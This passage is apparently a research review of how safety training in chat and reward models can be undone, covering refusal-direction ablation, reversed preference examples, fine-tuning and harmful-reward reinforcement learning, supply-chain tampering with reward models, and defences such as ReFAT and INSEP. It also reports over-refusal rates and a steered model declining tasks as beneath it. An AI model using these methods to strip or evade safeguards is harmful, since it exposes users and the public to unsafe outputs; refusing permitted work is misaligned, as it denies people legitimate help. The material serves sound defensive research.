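Shi and colleagues edited one feature directly in a very small test. They strengthened a feature for refusing harmful activities while the reward model scored 20 safety pairs and 20 chat pairs. The chosen answers gained an average of 1.04 points in the safety pairs and 0.02 in the chat pairs. In one pair that they examined closely, the chosen answer's score rose from 4.72 to 5.94 and the rejected answer's score didn't change. In SARM, weakening a feature would produce an equal and opposite change to strengthening it, but that can't be assumed here because the edit takes place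 before the network's last layers.

### Reversing the preference with examples

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built a reward model that takes its standard from examples. Before it scores an answer, it reads a few preference pairs, and its training teaches it to judge new answers by whatever preference those pairs share. The head returns two numbers for each answer, a utility $u$ and a confidence $s$. For answers 1 and 2, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

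$$\mu = \sigma(u_1 - u_2),$$

the Bradley–Terry formula again. The confidences set how tightly a Beta distribution, which spreads belief over probabilities between 0 and 1, gathers around $\mu$.

Training fits the labels but penalises distance from a flat distribution, in which every probability is equally likely. Hong and colleagues prove that the best $\mu$ then stays below 1, so the loss never pushes the reward model towards complete certainty. The penalty limits how strong a preference becomes, but it does not favour the harmless answer, because the flat distribution treats the two answers alike.

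To test how far the examples could steer the reward model, the researchers reversed the examples' labels in two datasets about harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. On new pairs, the model followed the reversed standard up to 89% of the time, preferring answers that the original labels marked as more harmful or dishonest. When the researchers reversed only some of the examples, the model's verdicts on moral dilemmas shifted roughly in proportion. The share of verdicts that followed the reversed standard differed from the share of reversed examples by 8 to 10 points on average.

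This effect is much stronger than the one in SAFER, but the reward model was built to follow examples, and ordinary reward models don't respond this way. When Hong and colleagues showed correctly labelled examples to a conventional Skywork model, its accuracy on RM-Bench fell from 70.2% to 67.8%, while their own model improved as it read more of them. Still, a model can prefer the more harmful answer in a pair it has never seen only if it can tell which answer is more harmful. Its ability to recognise harm must therefore have survived while its preference reversed, which is also what an edit to the reward head would be meant to achieve. The models had three and four billion parameters, and the researchers warn that such steering could favour harmful behaviour.

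### Does a reward model keep harmlessness separate?

An edit can remove safety cleanly only if the reward model represents harmlessness apart from the other things it rewards. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for such a separation in 54 reward models built on two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Their training data, HH-RLHF, comes in two parts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. A third of the models learned from each part alone, and a third from both. The models ranked this share of safety comparisons correctly:

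| Preferred behaviour | Trained on harmlessness | Trained on helpfulness | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse dangerous requests | 95.8% | 0.2% | 41.6% |
| Refuse offensive requests | 99.0% | 18.7% | 87.0% |
| Refuse unsafe requests (XSTest) | 98.7% | 11.5% | 86.1% |
| Answer harmless requests (XSTest) | 5.8% | 91.4% | 63.9% |

A reward model that doesn't value safety is evidently easy to make, since training on helpfulness alone produces one. Even unedited models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferred compliance in more than half of the comparisons about dangerous requests. Models trained on harmlessness, however, ranked a refusal above a proper answer for 94% of harmless questions, so a developer could have a good reason to weaken their preference for refusing.

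Tanwar and Atanasova then identified the neurons (single numbers inside the network) most active on each kind of data. The neurons common to the helpful and harmless sets made up about 50% of the two sets combined, compared with 30% for neurons chosen at random from the same layers. If the two sets are the same size, they share two thirds of their neurons. In the models trained on both aims, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the neurons specific to harmlessness lowered accuracy by only 1.2 and 0.8 points respectively, so the experiment found no group of neurons that mainly carried safety.

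This overlap doesn't guarantee that removing safety would damage helpfulness too, because an edit can delete a direction instead of switching off neurons. Suppose a hidden state has two neurons, helpfulness lies along $(1, 1)$, harmlessness lies along $(1, -1)$, and the reward head is $w = (3, 1)$. A text with $a$ units of helpfulness and $b$ of harmlessness scores $4a + 2b$. Both properties use both neurons, so a neuron-level analysis would find complete overlap. Switching off the first neuron leaves a score of $a - b$, which gives helpfulness less weight and penalizes harmlessness. But the two directions are at right angles, so deleting the harmlessness direction leaves $4a$, with helpfulness untouched.

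Another of their experiments gives some evidence of this kind of arrangement. They copied the activations of the shared neurons into the combined models, first from the helpful models and then from the harmless ones, and checked whether accuracy moved the same way both times. A score of 1 means that it always did, and −1 that it never did. On harmlessness tasks the score was −0.50, against 0.38 for random neurons. The shared neurons thus seem to take different values for the two aims, and a direction can capture a difference in values across the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks the score was close to zero, so the evidence there is weak.

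General damage to the models could also explain some of Tanwar and Atanasova's results. When they switched off the harmlessness neurons in the harmless models, accuracy fell by about 12 points on harmlessness tasks and rose slightly on helpfulness tasks. Switching off the helpfulness neurons in the helpful models did the reverse. They conclude that each set of neurons holds back the other aim. But on all five RewardBench safety tasks, in both kinds of model, accuracy moved towards the 50% expected from guessing. For unsafe requests in XSTest, for example, it went from 98.7% to 71.2% in the harmless models and from 11.5% to 27.5% in the helpful ones. Damage that made the scores less distinct would have the same effect, and the researchers report that scores bunched closer to zero.

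Helpfulness and safety may also conflict less in more capable models. Hong and colleagues mixed examples that favoured answering with examples that favoured refusing. As their three-billion-parameter Llama model improved on one behaviour, it got worse on the other, but some mixtures gave the four-billion-parameter Qwen model high accuracy on both. If more capable models do separate helpfulness from safety more clearly, it will be easier to make them both helpful and safe, and possibly easier to remove their safety without affecting their helpfulness.

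### From altered scores to a less safe policy

The risk to a safety-tuned model depends on three claims. First, the edit makes the reward model favour safe answers less. Second, a policy trained on the edited scores becomes less safe. Third, the policy keeps the rest of its ability, since a ruined model would be obvious and of little use to anyone. The four studies measured these parts:

| Study | Reward model size | What changed | Preference for safety | Policy trained on altered scores | Other abilities of the reward model |
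|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2 to 4.3 billion | Weight of one feature | Stronger | No | Other scores barely moved |
| Shi and colleagues | 1 and 3 billion | Training labels | About 20 points weaker | No | Chat accuracy held |
| Hong and colleagues | 3 and 4 billion | Examples in the input | Reversed, up to 89% of pairs | No | Not measured under reversal |
| Tanwar and Atanasova | Small (GPT-2, SmolLM2) | Neurons shared by both aims | 10 points weaker | No | Helpfulness accuracy fell 4 points |

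Hong and colleagues trained a policy with their reward model, but on mathematics and with correct examples. The policy scored 53.8% on a standard test, up from 37.2% and slightly ahead of a policy trained with exact answer checking. This shows that a policy can learn from such a reward model, but not what it would learn from a reversed one.

Evidence for the second and third claims comes from other studies. Gaebler and colleagues made policies with 12 to 20 billion parameters more harmful by reweighting written criteria, and Bhalla and colleagues saw safeguards weaken during ordinary DPO while general scores rose. Neither group edited a reward model's hidden states. *BiasReducer* connected an edited reward head to a trained policy, but its edits targeted wordiness and sycophancy. None of the studies described here supports all three claims by editing a safety direction. The reward models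 in the table are also much smaller than the 72-billion-parameter one that *Nemotron-Cascade* describes.

How far can one get by inference? The exponential tilt gives a rough answer. Take two policies with $\beta = 0.5$. The first is safety-tuned and complies with 1% of harmful requests before training. The second has had no safety training and complies with half of them. The best policy under each reward would then comply this often:

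| Reward for complying, relative to refusing | Safety-tuned start | Untuned start |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (values safety) | 0.02% | 2% |
| 0 (indifferent) | 1% | 50% |
| +1 | 7% | 88% |
| +2 | 36% | 98% |

A reward model that is indifferent to safety leaves a safety-tuned policy as safe as it was. The indifference matters more for an untuned policy, which would otherwise have learned to refuse from the reward. A safety-tuned policy becomes less safe only if the reward favours compliance, but this can happen without anyone reversing the safety preference. The reward models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained on helpfulness alone preferred compliance in nearly every comparison about dangerous requests, so removing harmlessness from a reward that also values helpfulness may well leave one that favours compliance.

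Actual training could weaken this effect. The training prompts have to include harmful requests, and the policy has to comply with some of them before the reward can reinforce compliance. If it complies 1% of the time and writes eight answers to each prompt, as in the mathematics training of Hong and colleagues, all eight will be refusals for 92% of harmful prompts, and training on those prompts will give no information about whether compliance earns more reward. The earlier length-penalty experiment, in which behaviour changed far less than the formula predicted, is another reason to trust the direction of the effects in the table more than their size.

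### Is safety too spread out to remove?

Deleting one direction did not reliably reduce sycophancy, and it might not reliably stop a reward model from valuing safety either. Safety covers fraud, violence, privacy, slurs and other topics. The SAE studies found many features for it, 32 in SAFER and at least six among SARM's published examples. Shi and colleagues also mapped the features of four models in two dimensions, and the safety-related features sit close together on these maps. The mapping method, UMAP, keeps neighbours together but distorts larger distances, so a tight cluster on the map can still span many directions.

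The spread makes it unlikely that deleting any single direction would remove everything. It offers less protection against an edit that covers several directions at once, as the correction for position bias did. Even many directions can make up a small share of the hidden state. In a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, 32 directions at right angles span 1.6% of the dimensions. If other properties were unrelated to those directions, deleting all 32 would hardly affect the rest of the reward.

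It matters more whether safety overlaps with things the reward model needs, as sycophancy does. The evidence is mixed. The shared neurons suggest an overlap with helpfulness, and the nearly identical "safety" and "values" directions that Eldagla and colleagues found suggest an overlap with other ethical judgements. But in SAFER, safety accuracy fell by 20 points while chat accuracy held steady, so a reward model can lose much of its preference for safety without losing its judgement of ordinary answers. SAFER retrained the model, though, and retraining can rearrange parts of a model that an edit would have to leave as they are.

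Fein and colleagues used a classifier test for length. The same test could show how much of harmlessness remains after one direction is deleted, but none of the four studies ran it for that purpose.

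## What does this add to the ways safety training can already be undone?

Editing a reward model is an indirect way to make a chatbot less safe, because someone must then train the chatbot on the altered scores. A person who has the chatbot's weights can change them directly. The added risk therefore depends on how well direct changes already work, and on whether anyone can edit the reward model but not the chatbot.

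### Editing the policy

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed that refusal in open-weight chat models depends heavily on one direction in the policy, which people with the weights could suppress.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) connects refusal with what a model prefers to do. The researchers gave two open-weight models pairs of tasks and recorded which task each model completed. They turned these choices into a score for each task, much as the Bradley–Terry formula turns comparisons into rewards, and fitted a linear function of the hidden state to the scores. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

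In Gemma, shifting the hidden states along this preference direction changed both which task the model chose and whether it refused. Shifting them one way raised compliance with a set of harmful requests from none to 65%. Shifting them the other way lowered compliance from 100% to 70% on harmless requests and from 100% to 35% on sensitive ones. Gilg and colleagues distinguish this direction from the refusal direction because shifting Gemma against its preferences didn't always produce a refusal, and shifting it the opposite way sometimes made it turn down work as beneath it.

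This suggests that a model's preferences and its refusals can share part of their internal representation, but it is only indirect evidence about reward models. The direction belongs to a policy and predicts which task the policy will choose, not how a reward model will score an answer. It also seems to track whatever the model currently favours rather than harmlessness, because when the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character, harmful tasks scored higher along the direction than harmless ones. In the larger Qwen model, the direction predicted choices well, but shifting the hidden states along it had no comparable effect.

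Other edits change the weights. In *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025) used methods developed for correcting single facts in a language model to change its moral choices. The edits could make the model behave better or worse, in one scenario or across many, and needed far fewer resources than retraining. Most of the tests used short moral scenarios, so they measure the model's moral judgements more than how often it would comply with a harmful request.

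### When do harmfulness directions form?

Maruyama and Pace followed one model, Olmo 3 7B, through 39 checkpoints (saved copies) from the start of pretraining to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint they compared harmful prompts with ordinary ones to compute difference-of-means directions for seven kinds of harm, including violence, privacy violations and financial crime.

Early in training, the directions separated harmful prompts from harmless ones by their different vocabulary. Their AUC was about 0.9 even in a nearly untrained network, which can't have learned what harm is. When the researchers had a language model rewrite the test prompts in other words, the early AUC fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, and it recovered only as training went on.

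Two further tests narrow down when useful directions appear. Directions computed at about 80,000 pretraining steps or later also separated harmful from harmless prompts at most later checkpoints, including those after safety training. From about 100,000 steps, more than 800,000 steps before pretraining ended, the directions could also modestly change how often the finished chat model refused. Directions computed after fine-tuning had a much stronger effect.

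Safety training thus seems to build on a distinction the model has already learned. Reward models probably inherit this distinction from the language models they are built on, although the Olmo study didn't test a reward model. Someone editing a reward model might therefore find usable harmfulness directions even if its preference data contained little about safety. They would probably need several directions, because the seven directions never merged into one, and the privacy direction remained quite distinct from the others.

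Refusals also did not consistently follow the chat model's representation of harmfulness. Shifting its hidden states towards harmfulness made it refuse nearly everything in some cases, but shifting them the other way lowered refusals only slightly from the usual 32% on a mixed set of prompts. A model can also stop refusing and still know what is harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites evidence that models may still represent a request as harmful while they answer it.

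These results need confirmation because the write-up is exploratory and covers one layer of one model. The forum LessWrong also automatically rejected it under a rule against text written with language models.

### Fine-tuning on examples, or on a reward

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how well nine established forms of tampering work on 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters. Five of the models had built-in defences. For each model and form of tampering, they searched for the version of the tampering that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a knowledge test by more than a tenth. An automatic grader rated how harmful the answers were on a scale from 0 to 1.

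For every model, at least one attack raised the harmfulness rating above 0.74, and undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights on harmful examples gave an average rating of 0.82. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more harmful, though less so. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with as models with eight billion.

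These figures are more meaningful because they exclude models that lost too much ability, which will agree to harmful requests but can't help much with them. Without that limit, the version of Qwen3-8B that looked most harmful answered 18% of the knowledge questions correctly, down from 59%.

*TamperBench* doesn't cover training on an altered reward. Feng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Token Buncher*, compared it with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. They gave both methods the same harmful requests and similar computing power, and ran supervised fine-tuning at three intensities. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were:

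| Training | Unsafe answers | School maths | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% | 57% |
| Supervised, gentlest | 30% | 88% | 57% |
| Supervised, middle | 66% | 33% | 50% |
| Supervised, strongest | 68% | 49% | 46% |
| Reinforcement learning on a harmful reward | 79% | 89% | 57% |

Supervised fine-tuning either left much of the model's safety behaviour in place or damaged its other abilities. Reinforcement learning produced the most unsafe answers and barely reduced the model's performance in maths or general knowledge. On harmful questions that need expert knowledge, reinforcement learning raised the model's accuracy from 15% to 65%, compared with at most 52% after supervised fine-tuning.

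The gap between the methods may be smaller than it looks in this table. Feng and colleagues tried three intensities, while Hossain and colleagues searched much more widely and found supervised attacks that were effective and kept at least nine tenths of the model's score on the knowledge test. Still, the experiment by Feng and colleagues helps with one doubt about altered rewards, whether a safety-tuned policy complies often enough for a reward to reinforce compliance. Before the attack, their models gave unsafe answers to between 6% and 22% of test requests. At a rate of 8%, eight answers to a prompt would include at least one unsafe answer about half the time.

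A customer can get a similar result without access to the weights. Some companies offer reinforcement learning as a service, where the customer supplies prompts and a reward function and the company runs and updates the model. In *Bait*, Huang, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) used a commercial service of this kind to train a 20-billion-parameter model on a reward that favoured harmful answers, for about $20. On three benchmarks, the model's harmfulness scores rose from 0–5 to 53–79 out of 100. The model also complied with a kind of harmful request that didn't appear in its training data.

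The effect was weaker when the researchers mixed a minority of harmful prompts into training on an ordinary task. A two-billion-parameter model reached a score of 37, and an eight-billion-parameter model reached only 11. Perhaps the larger model complied too rarely at first for the reward to reinforce compliance. Both models performed the ordinary task almost perfectly, so a customer who checked only that task wouldn't notice that the smaller model had become much less safe.

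These two studies show that training on a bad reward can make a safety-tuned policy much less safe while leaving its abilities nearly intact. That evidence was missing for edited reward models. But neither team edited a latent direction. Both used scoring models that rewarded harm outright, which shows that someone who controls the reward can make a policy unsafe without editing a latent direction.

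### Comparing the routes

None of these studies tries all three routes on the same model, so the comparison is rough:

| | Editing the policy | Fine-tuning it on examples | Training it on an altered reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Policy weights | Policy weights or a fine-tuning service | Policy weights, a service that accepts customers' rewards, or a reward model that others use |
| Cost | Lowest, with little or no training | Under an hour on two data-centre GPUs for models up to eight billion parameters | About the same, or $20 through a service |
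| Breadth of change | From one scenario to refusal in general | General, and can happen with harmless data | General, including a kind of request absent from training |
| Damage to ability | Small for moderate edits, severe for strong ones | Slight to severe | Slight in the models tested |
| Visibility | The original developer can't see a private copy | A service can inspect the example answers | A service sees the scores but not how the customer computes them |

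The evidence in the last column comes from rewards that explicitly favour harm. A reward model that merely stopped valuing safety would probably have a weaker effect, because it wouldn't push a safety-tuned policy towards compliance.

### Someone with the weights, or a paying customer

One view is that reward editing adds little, because anyone who has the weights can already undo safety training more directly. The figures for open-weight models support this. Undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reach at least 0.86 out of 1 on the scale in *TamperBench*, so a new method could raise the rating by 0.14 at most. Defences built into the policy have made little difference so far. An attacker using a reward model would have to find the right directions, check that the edit worked and then run reinforcement learning. Someone who wants the better-preserved abilities that Feng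 and colleagues found can reward harm directly, without editing a reward model.

A customer of a fine-tuning service is in a different position because they can't edit the policy's weights. Supervised fine-tuning requires the customer to hand over example answers, which the provider can screen, but reinforcement learning uses no example answers and the customer does the scoring. Feng and colleagues list OpenAI, Thinking Machines and Amazon among the companies that offer such training. Customers who can choose the reward add to the risk, but again they don't need latent editing to do so. The provider sees the same kind of scores whether they come from an edited reward model or from one that openly favours harm. Huang, Balashankar and colleagues therefore propose that providers test the scores by mixing in answers known to be harmful and checking whether the customer's reward function favours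 them.

Reward editing may matter more for customers who mean no harm. A company that wants its medical assistant to refuse fewer reasonable questions might weaken a direction in the reward model that seems to represent excessive caution. If that direction overlaps with harmlessness, the company could unintentionally train a less safe assistant. Hossain and colleagues found that even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safeguards, so such an accident is plausible, although nobody has yet shown one with an edited reward model.

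### Someone who supplies the reward model

The opposing view is that altering a reward model can affect policies that the person who altered it never edits. Editing a private copy of a chatbot gives an attacker one unsafe chatbot, but a supplier who alters a popular reward model could influence every policy that other developers train with it, and those developers would pay for the training. An insider could do the same within one company.

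Several papers make this credible, but none demonstrates it. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes RLHF as highly sensitive to the reward model and cites earlier attacks that changed policies by tampering with human feedback. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025), which covers deep reinforcement learning more generally, warns that models trained with a compromised component inherit its hidden flaw. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), which compares web and language model security, treats third-party models and training providers as supply-chain risks for the same reason.

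The closest example of a developer unknowingly using a flawed reward model involves accidental labeling errors. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), the researchers fitted reward models to preference data with wrong labels, then used those models to train policies. In the published examples, policies trained with three of these reward models complied with harmful requests. A policy trained with a fourth, whose fitting method excluded suspect labels, refused. The researchers were presenting that fourth method and selected the examples, so the examples don't show how often the problem occurs. They suggest that a flaw in a reward model can pass into a policy without anyone intending it.

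There are also good replies to the supplier argument. A tampered policy can spread too, since people upload open-weight chat models for others to download and build on. Someone who can alter a company's reward model may also have access to its preference data or to the policy. Shi and colleagues showed that reversing a small share of the training labels is enough to weaken a reward model's preference for safety. An insider therefore wouldn't need a latent edit, although it would avoid retraining the reward model. A flaw in the reward model also has to survive the developer's own training process, and the developer may notice it when testing the finished policy.

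How reassuring these replies are depends on what developers do. Those who build their own reward models face little risk from an outside supplier, and those who test for safety after training would probably notice a large change. A small team that downloads a reward model, trains with it and checks only helpfulness and general ability would be the most exposed. Bhalla and colleagues found that these can improve while safeguards weaken.

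Reward editing seems to add little for people who control the policy or choose the reward, since they have simpler methods that have been shown to work. It adds a distinct risk mainly when one party supplies a reward model and another trusts it. The size of that risk is unknown, because nobody has traced the effect of an edited safety direction on a policy that a second developer trained.

Such an edit could also be hard to spot by inspecting the model. In a reward model with eight billion parameters and a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, changing only the reward head affects about one parameter in two million. Comparing the file with a trusted copy would reveal the edit at once, which is one reason *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* recommends checking where models come from and whether anyone has altered them. But if the supplier made the edit before the first release, developers would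 have no clean copy for comparison and would have to test how the reward model scores safe and harmful answers.

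## Can a model be trained to keep its safety behaviour after tampering?

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't stop others from editing them. Some researchers therefore try to train policies that still refuse after being edited, a property called tamper resistance. Most of this work concerns one edit, known to its users as abliteration, which suppresses the refusal direction.

### Refusals that give reasons

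Chat models tend to refuse in nearly the same few words, whatever the request. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspect that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction that is easy to find. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to 4,289 harmful prompts. Each one gives a neutral overview of the topic, then refuses, then explains what is wrong with the request. The researchers fine-tuned three small chat models on these refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary answers. They then suppressed the refusal direction in the original and the fine-tuned models and counted how many of 550 harmful questions each model refused:

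| Model | Original model, before → after the edit | With longer refusals, before → after | General knowledge with longer refusals, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100% → 21% | 100% → 93% | 46.4% → 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 93% → 15% | 100% → 91% | 65.0% → 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 94% → 14% | 100% → 97% | 59.6% → 54.4% |

The extra training lowered general-knowledge scores by at most 1.3 points. The edit then damaged two of the defended models more than the originals, which lost no more than 1.6 points. About a tenth of the defended Llama model's answers became incoherent. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with general ability. That would help the defender, because an attacker would have to accept a worse model.

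Their explanation of why the defence works is less convincing. They found that the edit shrinks the distance between the average hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts less in the defended models. But after the edit, the Llama model trained on longer refusals had a smaller distance than the original (61 against 83) and still refused far more of the questions (93% against 21%). Something other than distance must explain the difference. Perhaps the model now commits to a refusal only after the neutral overview in its answer, while the edit targets a signal in the prompt. Some of the benefit could also come from additional safety training of any kind. The main comparison doesn't rule this out, because it is with the original models rather than with models fine-tuned on short refusals to the same prompts.

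### Learning to refuse without the usual cue

Another defence suppresses the refusal direction during training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues developed it in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) after studying jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. In three models, successful jailbreaks of four kinds all shifted the hidden state against the refusal direction. When the researchers restored the hidden state's usual value along that direction, most jailbreaks stopped working.

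Adversarial training prepares a model for the worst disturbance it might meet. In this case the goal is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_{\delta}\ s_\theta(h_x + \delta)\Big],$$

where $h_x$ is the hidden state for a harmful prompt $x$, $\delta$ is a disturbance of limited size, and $s_\theta$ measures how strongly the model with weights $\theta$ favours refusing over complying. Searching for the worst $\delta$ usually takes a lot of computing. Yu and colleagues found that removing the refusal feature (their name for the difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless prompts) comes close to the worst case and needs no search. For each batch, their method, ReFAT, computes the feature from a fresh random sample of prompts. It sets the feature's value in harmful prompts to the average for harmless ones, then trains the model to refuse. The model therefore has to learn to recognise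 harm from other evidence.

Yu and colleagues report that ReFAT made three models much more robust to jailbreaks, with less computation than earlier adversarial training. In a later paper that proposed a rival defence, ReFAT did much worse when tested against edits to the weights.

### Hiding the direction

Neither longer refusals nor ReFAT sets out to stop an attacker from computing a refusal direction. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, try to make that computation useless by removing the contrast it relies on. At each layer they take the hidden state at the end of the prompt and measure its component $p$ along the difference-of-means direction. The separability of harmful prompts $H$ and benign prompts $B$ is then

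$$d = \frac{(\bar p_H - \bar p_B)^2}{\mathrm{Var}_H(p) + \mathrm{Var}_B(p)}.$$

Suppose harmful prompts average 3 along the direction and benign ones average 1, with a variance of 0.5 in each group. Then $d = 2^2/1 = 4$. Halving every hidden state would halve the gap and quarter the variances, so $d$ would still be 4. The model can reduce $d$ only by making the two groups overlap.

The simplest way to do that would be to destroy the model's sense of what is harmful. The training loss therefore has three more terms:

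$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_d\,\frac{d(\theta)}{d(\theta_0)} + \lambda_r \mathcal{R} + \lambda_c \mathcal{C} + \lambda_p \mathcal{P}.$$

$\theta_0$ is the model before training. $\mathcal{R}$ is low when the model still gives its original refusals, and $\mathcal{C}$ is low when it still gives its original answers to harmless prompts. $\mathcal{P}$ is low when the model refuses even though someone has written a compliant opening for its answer. At each step, the method draws 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, picks the 64 of each kind that are easiest to tell apart, and recomputes the direction. The method trains a small adapter and leaves the original weights frozen.

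In the one-billion-parameter Llama-3.2 model, 150 training steps reduced the gap between the group averages from 2.13 to 0.09 and more than tripled the spread within each group. The AUC along the direction fell from almost 1 to roughly 0.5–0.6, depending on the run. Another direction still separated the two kinds of prompt almost perfectly, so the model hadn't lost the distinction. Removing that direction from the defended model gave a harm score of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.40 for the undefended model. The defended model's refusals evidently don't depend on either direction alone.

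Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models from six families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They attacked each model with four edits to the weights and with prefilled answer openings. Harm alone would be a misleading measure, because a model that babbles or refuses everything does little harm. One defence brought the small Llama model's harm close to zero, but the model then refused nearly nine in ten harmless requests. The researchers therefore rank defences by a composite score:

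$$(1-\text{harm}) \times \min(\text{coherence},\ \text{directness},\ 1-\text{over-refusal}) \times \min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\text{knowledge}}{\text{original knowledge}}\right).$$

Directness is the share of answers that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. Averaged over the models, the results were:

| Defence | What it does | Harm | Composite | Composite under the worst attack |
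|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | Hides the refusal direction | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Representation Rerouting | Diverts the hidden states of harmful text | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| ART | Trains refusal to survive removal of a direction | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| LAT | Trains against disturbed hidden states | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Booster | Aims to resist harmful fine-tuning | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| None | – | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
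| ReFAT | Trains refusal without the refusal feature | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| AMRA | Replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.33 |

INSEP had little effect on ability in most models. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.3% on general knowledge with it and 78.2% without it, and its refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 5% to 6%. Phi-4 was the clearest exception, refusing about 22% of harmless requests after INSEP training. On Mistral-7B, INSEP's composite score was only 0.63, and Representation Rerouting narrowly beat it under the worst attack.

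An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B supports the proposed mechanism. Removing the separability term lowered the composite from 0.88 to 0.71 and raised harm after a standard edit of the refusal direction from 0.05 to 0.38. The undefended model's harm was 0.80, so the other terms alone provide considerable protection.

On five of the eight models, ReFAT scored below the undefended version. This result should be read with caution because Brugere and colleagues retrained ReFAT themselves and didn't run the jailbreak prompts it was designed to resist. Poor settings don't seem to fully explain the low scores. The researchers tried 100 configurations on Qwen2.5-7B, and the best of the three they report scored 0.40, compared with 0.50 for the undefended model.

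INSEP's result also needs an independent test, since its developers chose both the attacks and the score. Most attacks computed the direction from prompts drawn from the same public collections as INSEP's training data. A check with an unrelated collection also gave low harm, though only on the smallest Llama model. An attacker who searched several positions near the end of the prompt raised that model's worst-case harm to 0.33, and a version of INSEP trained on five positions reduced this to 0.13. INSEP targets one direction at a time, and an attack that removes several was the strongest against it on four of the eight models. Brugere and colleagues didn't test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model, and they claim only that INSEP makes an attack harder.

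### Surviving later fine-tuning

Someone who retrains a model doesn't need to find a direction. Tamirisa and colleagues address this threat in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025. The idea behind tamper-resistant training is to simulate the attack in advance. If $A(\theta)$ stands for the weights after an attacker has fine-tuned $\theta$, the developer looks for weights that minimise

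$$\mathbb{E}_A\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ability}}(\theta).$$

The first term trains the model to behave safely after the attack, and the second trains it to keep its normal ability before the attack. The expectation covers only the attacks the developer simulates, so a longer or different fine-tuning run may still succeed.

Later evidence on such defences is discouraging. *Open-weight LLM fine-tuning defenses are susceptible to simple attacks* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared ART with the defence by Tamirisa and colleagues, using edits to the refusal direction and prefilled openings as the attacks. Brugere and colleagues also ran a short test of harmful fine-tuning on the small Llama model. After 100 steps, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.73 and the defended ones scored between 0.71 and 0.79. INSEP scored 0.72, and Booster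 scored 0.76 even though its developers designed it for this threat.

The test covers one very small model and leaves out the defence by Tamirisa and colleagues, but its result agrees with *TamperBench*, where built-in defences also failed. Tamper resistance can be specific to one kind of tampering. INSEP held the same Llama model's harm to 0.15 under the worst edit to the weights, compared with 0.83 for the undefended model, but it made almost no difference once someone fine-tuned the model.

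### Does ordinary safety training make a difference?

Developers might not need a special defence if some standard way of teaching refusal were more robust than others. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, compared three, each applied to three pretrained models with eight or nine billion parameters. The first is plain supervised fine-tuning, and a reasoning-augmented version adds an explanation of why the request is safe or harmful before the answer. The third, ORPO, trains on preference pairs, as DPO does. The table gives the share of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded, followed by the share of 250 harmless requests that the model refused:

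| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% / 6% | 59% / 0% | 51% / 17% |
| Supervised | 48% / 60% | 44% / 36% | 35% / 62% |
| Reasoning-augmented | 45% / 43% | 39% / 1% | 37% / 24% |
| Preference (ORPO) | 22% / 34% | 3% / 32% | 19% / 32% |

Preference training resisted jailbreaks best in all three models. Reasoning helped little against these jailbreaks, but it greatly reduced unnecessary refusals compared with plain supervised training. On a second set of 420 harmful prompts, reasoning cut successful attacks on Llama from 34% to 7%, and preference training cut them to 1%.

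The training data wasn't fully matched across methods, which weakens the case for preference training. The supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, of which 4,000 concerned safety, while ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. ORPO's lead could come partly from training on more safety examples.

The experiment also tested jailbreaks rather than tampering. After reasoning-augmented training, the refusal signal in Llama and Qwen grew gradually across the layers instead of peaking in the middle. This might make it harder to remove, but Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this. They did add the refusal direction to the hidden states to make the models more cautious, which worked fairly well in Gemma. In Llama, adding enough of it reduced accuracy on knowledge questions to between zero and 4%, so refusal and general ability seem to overlap in that model.

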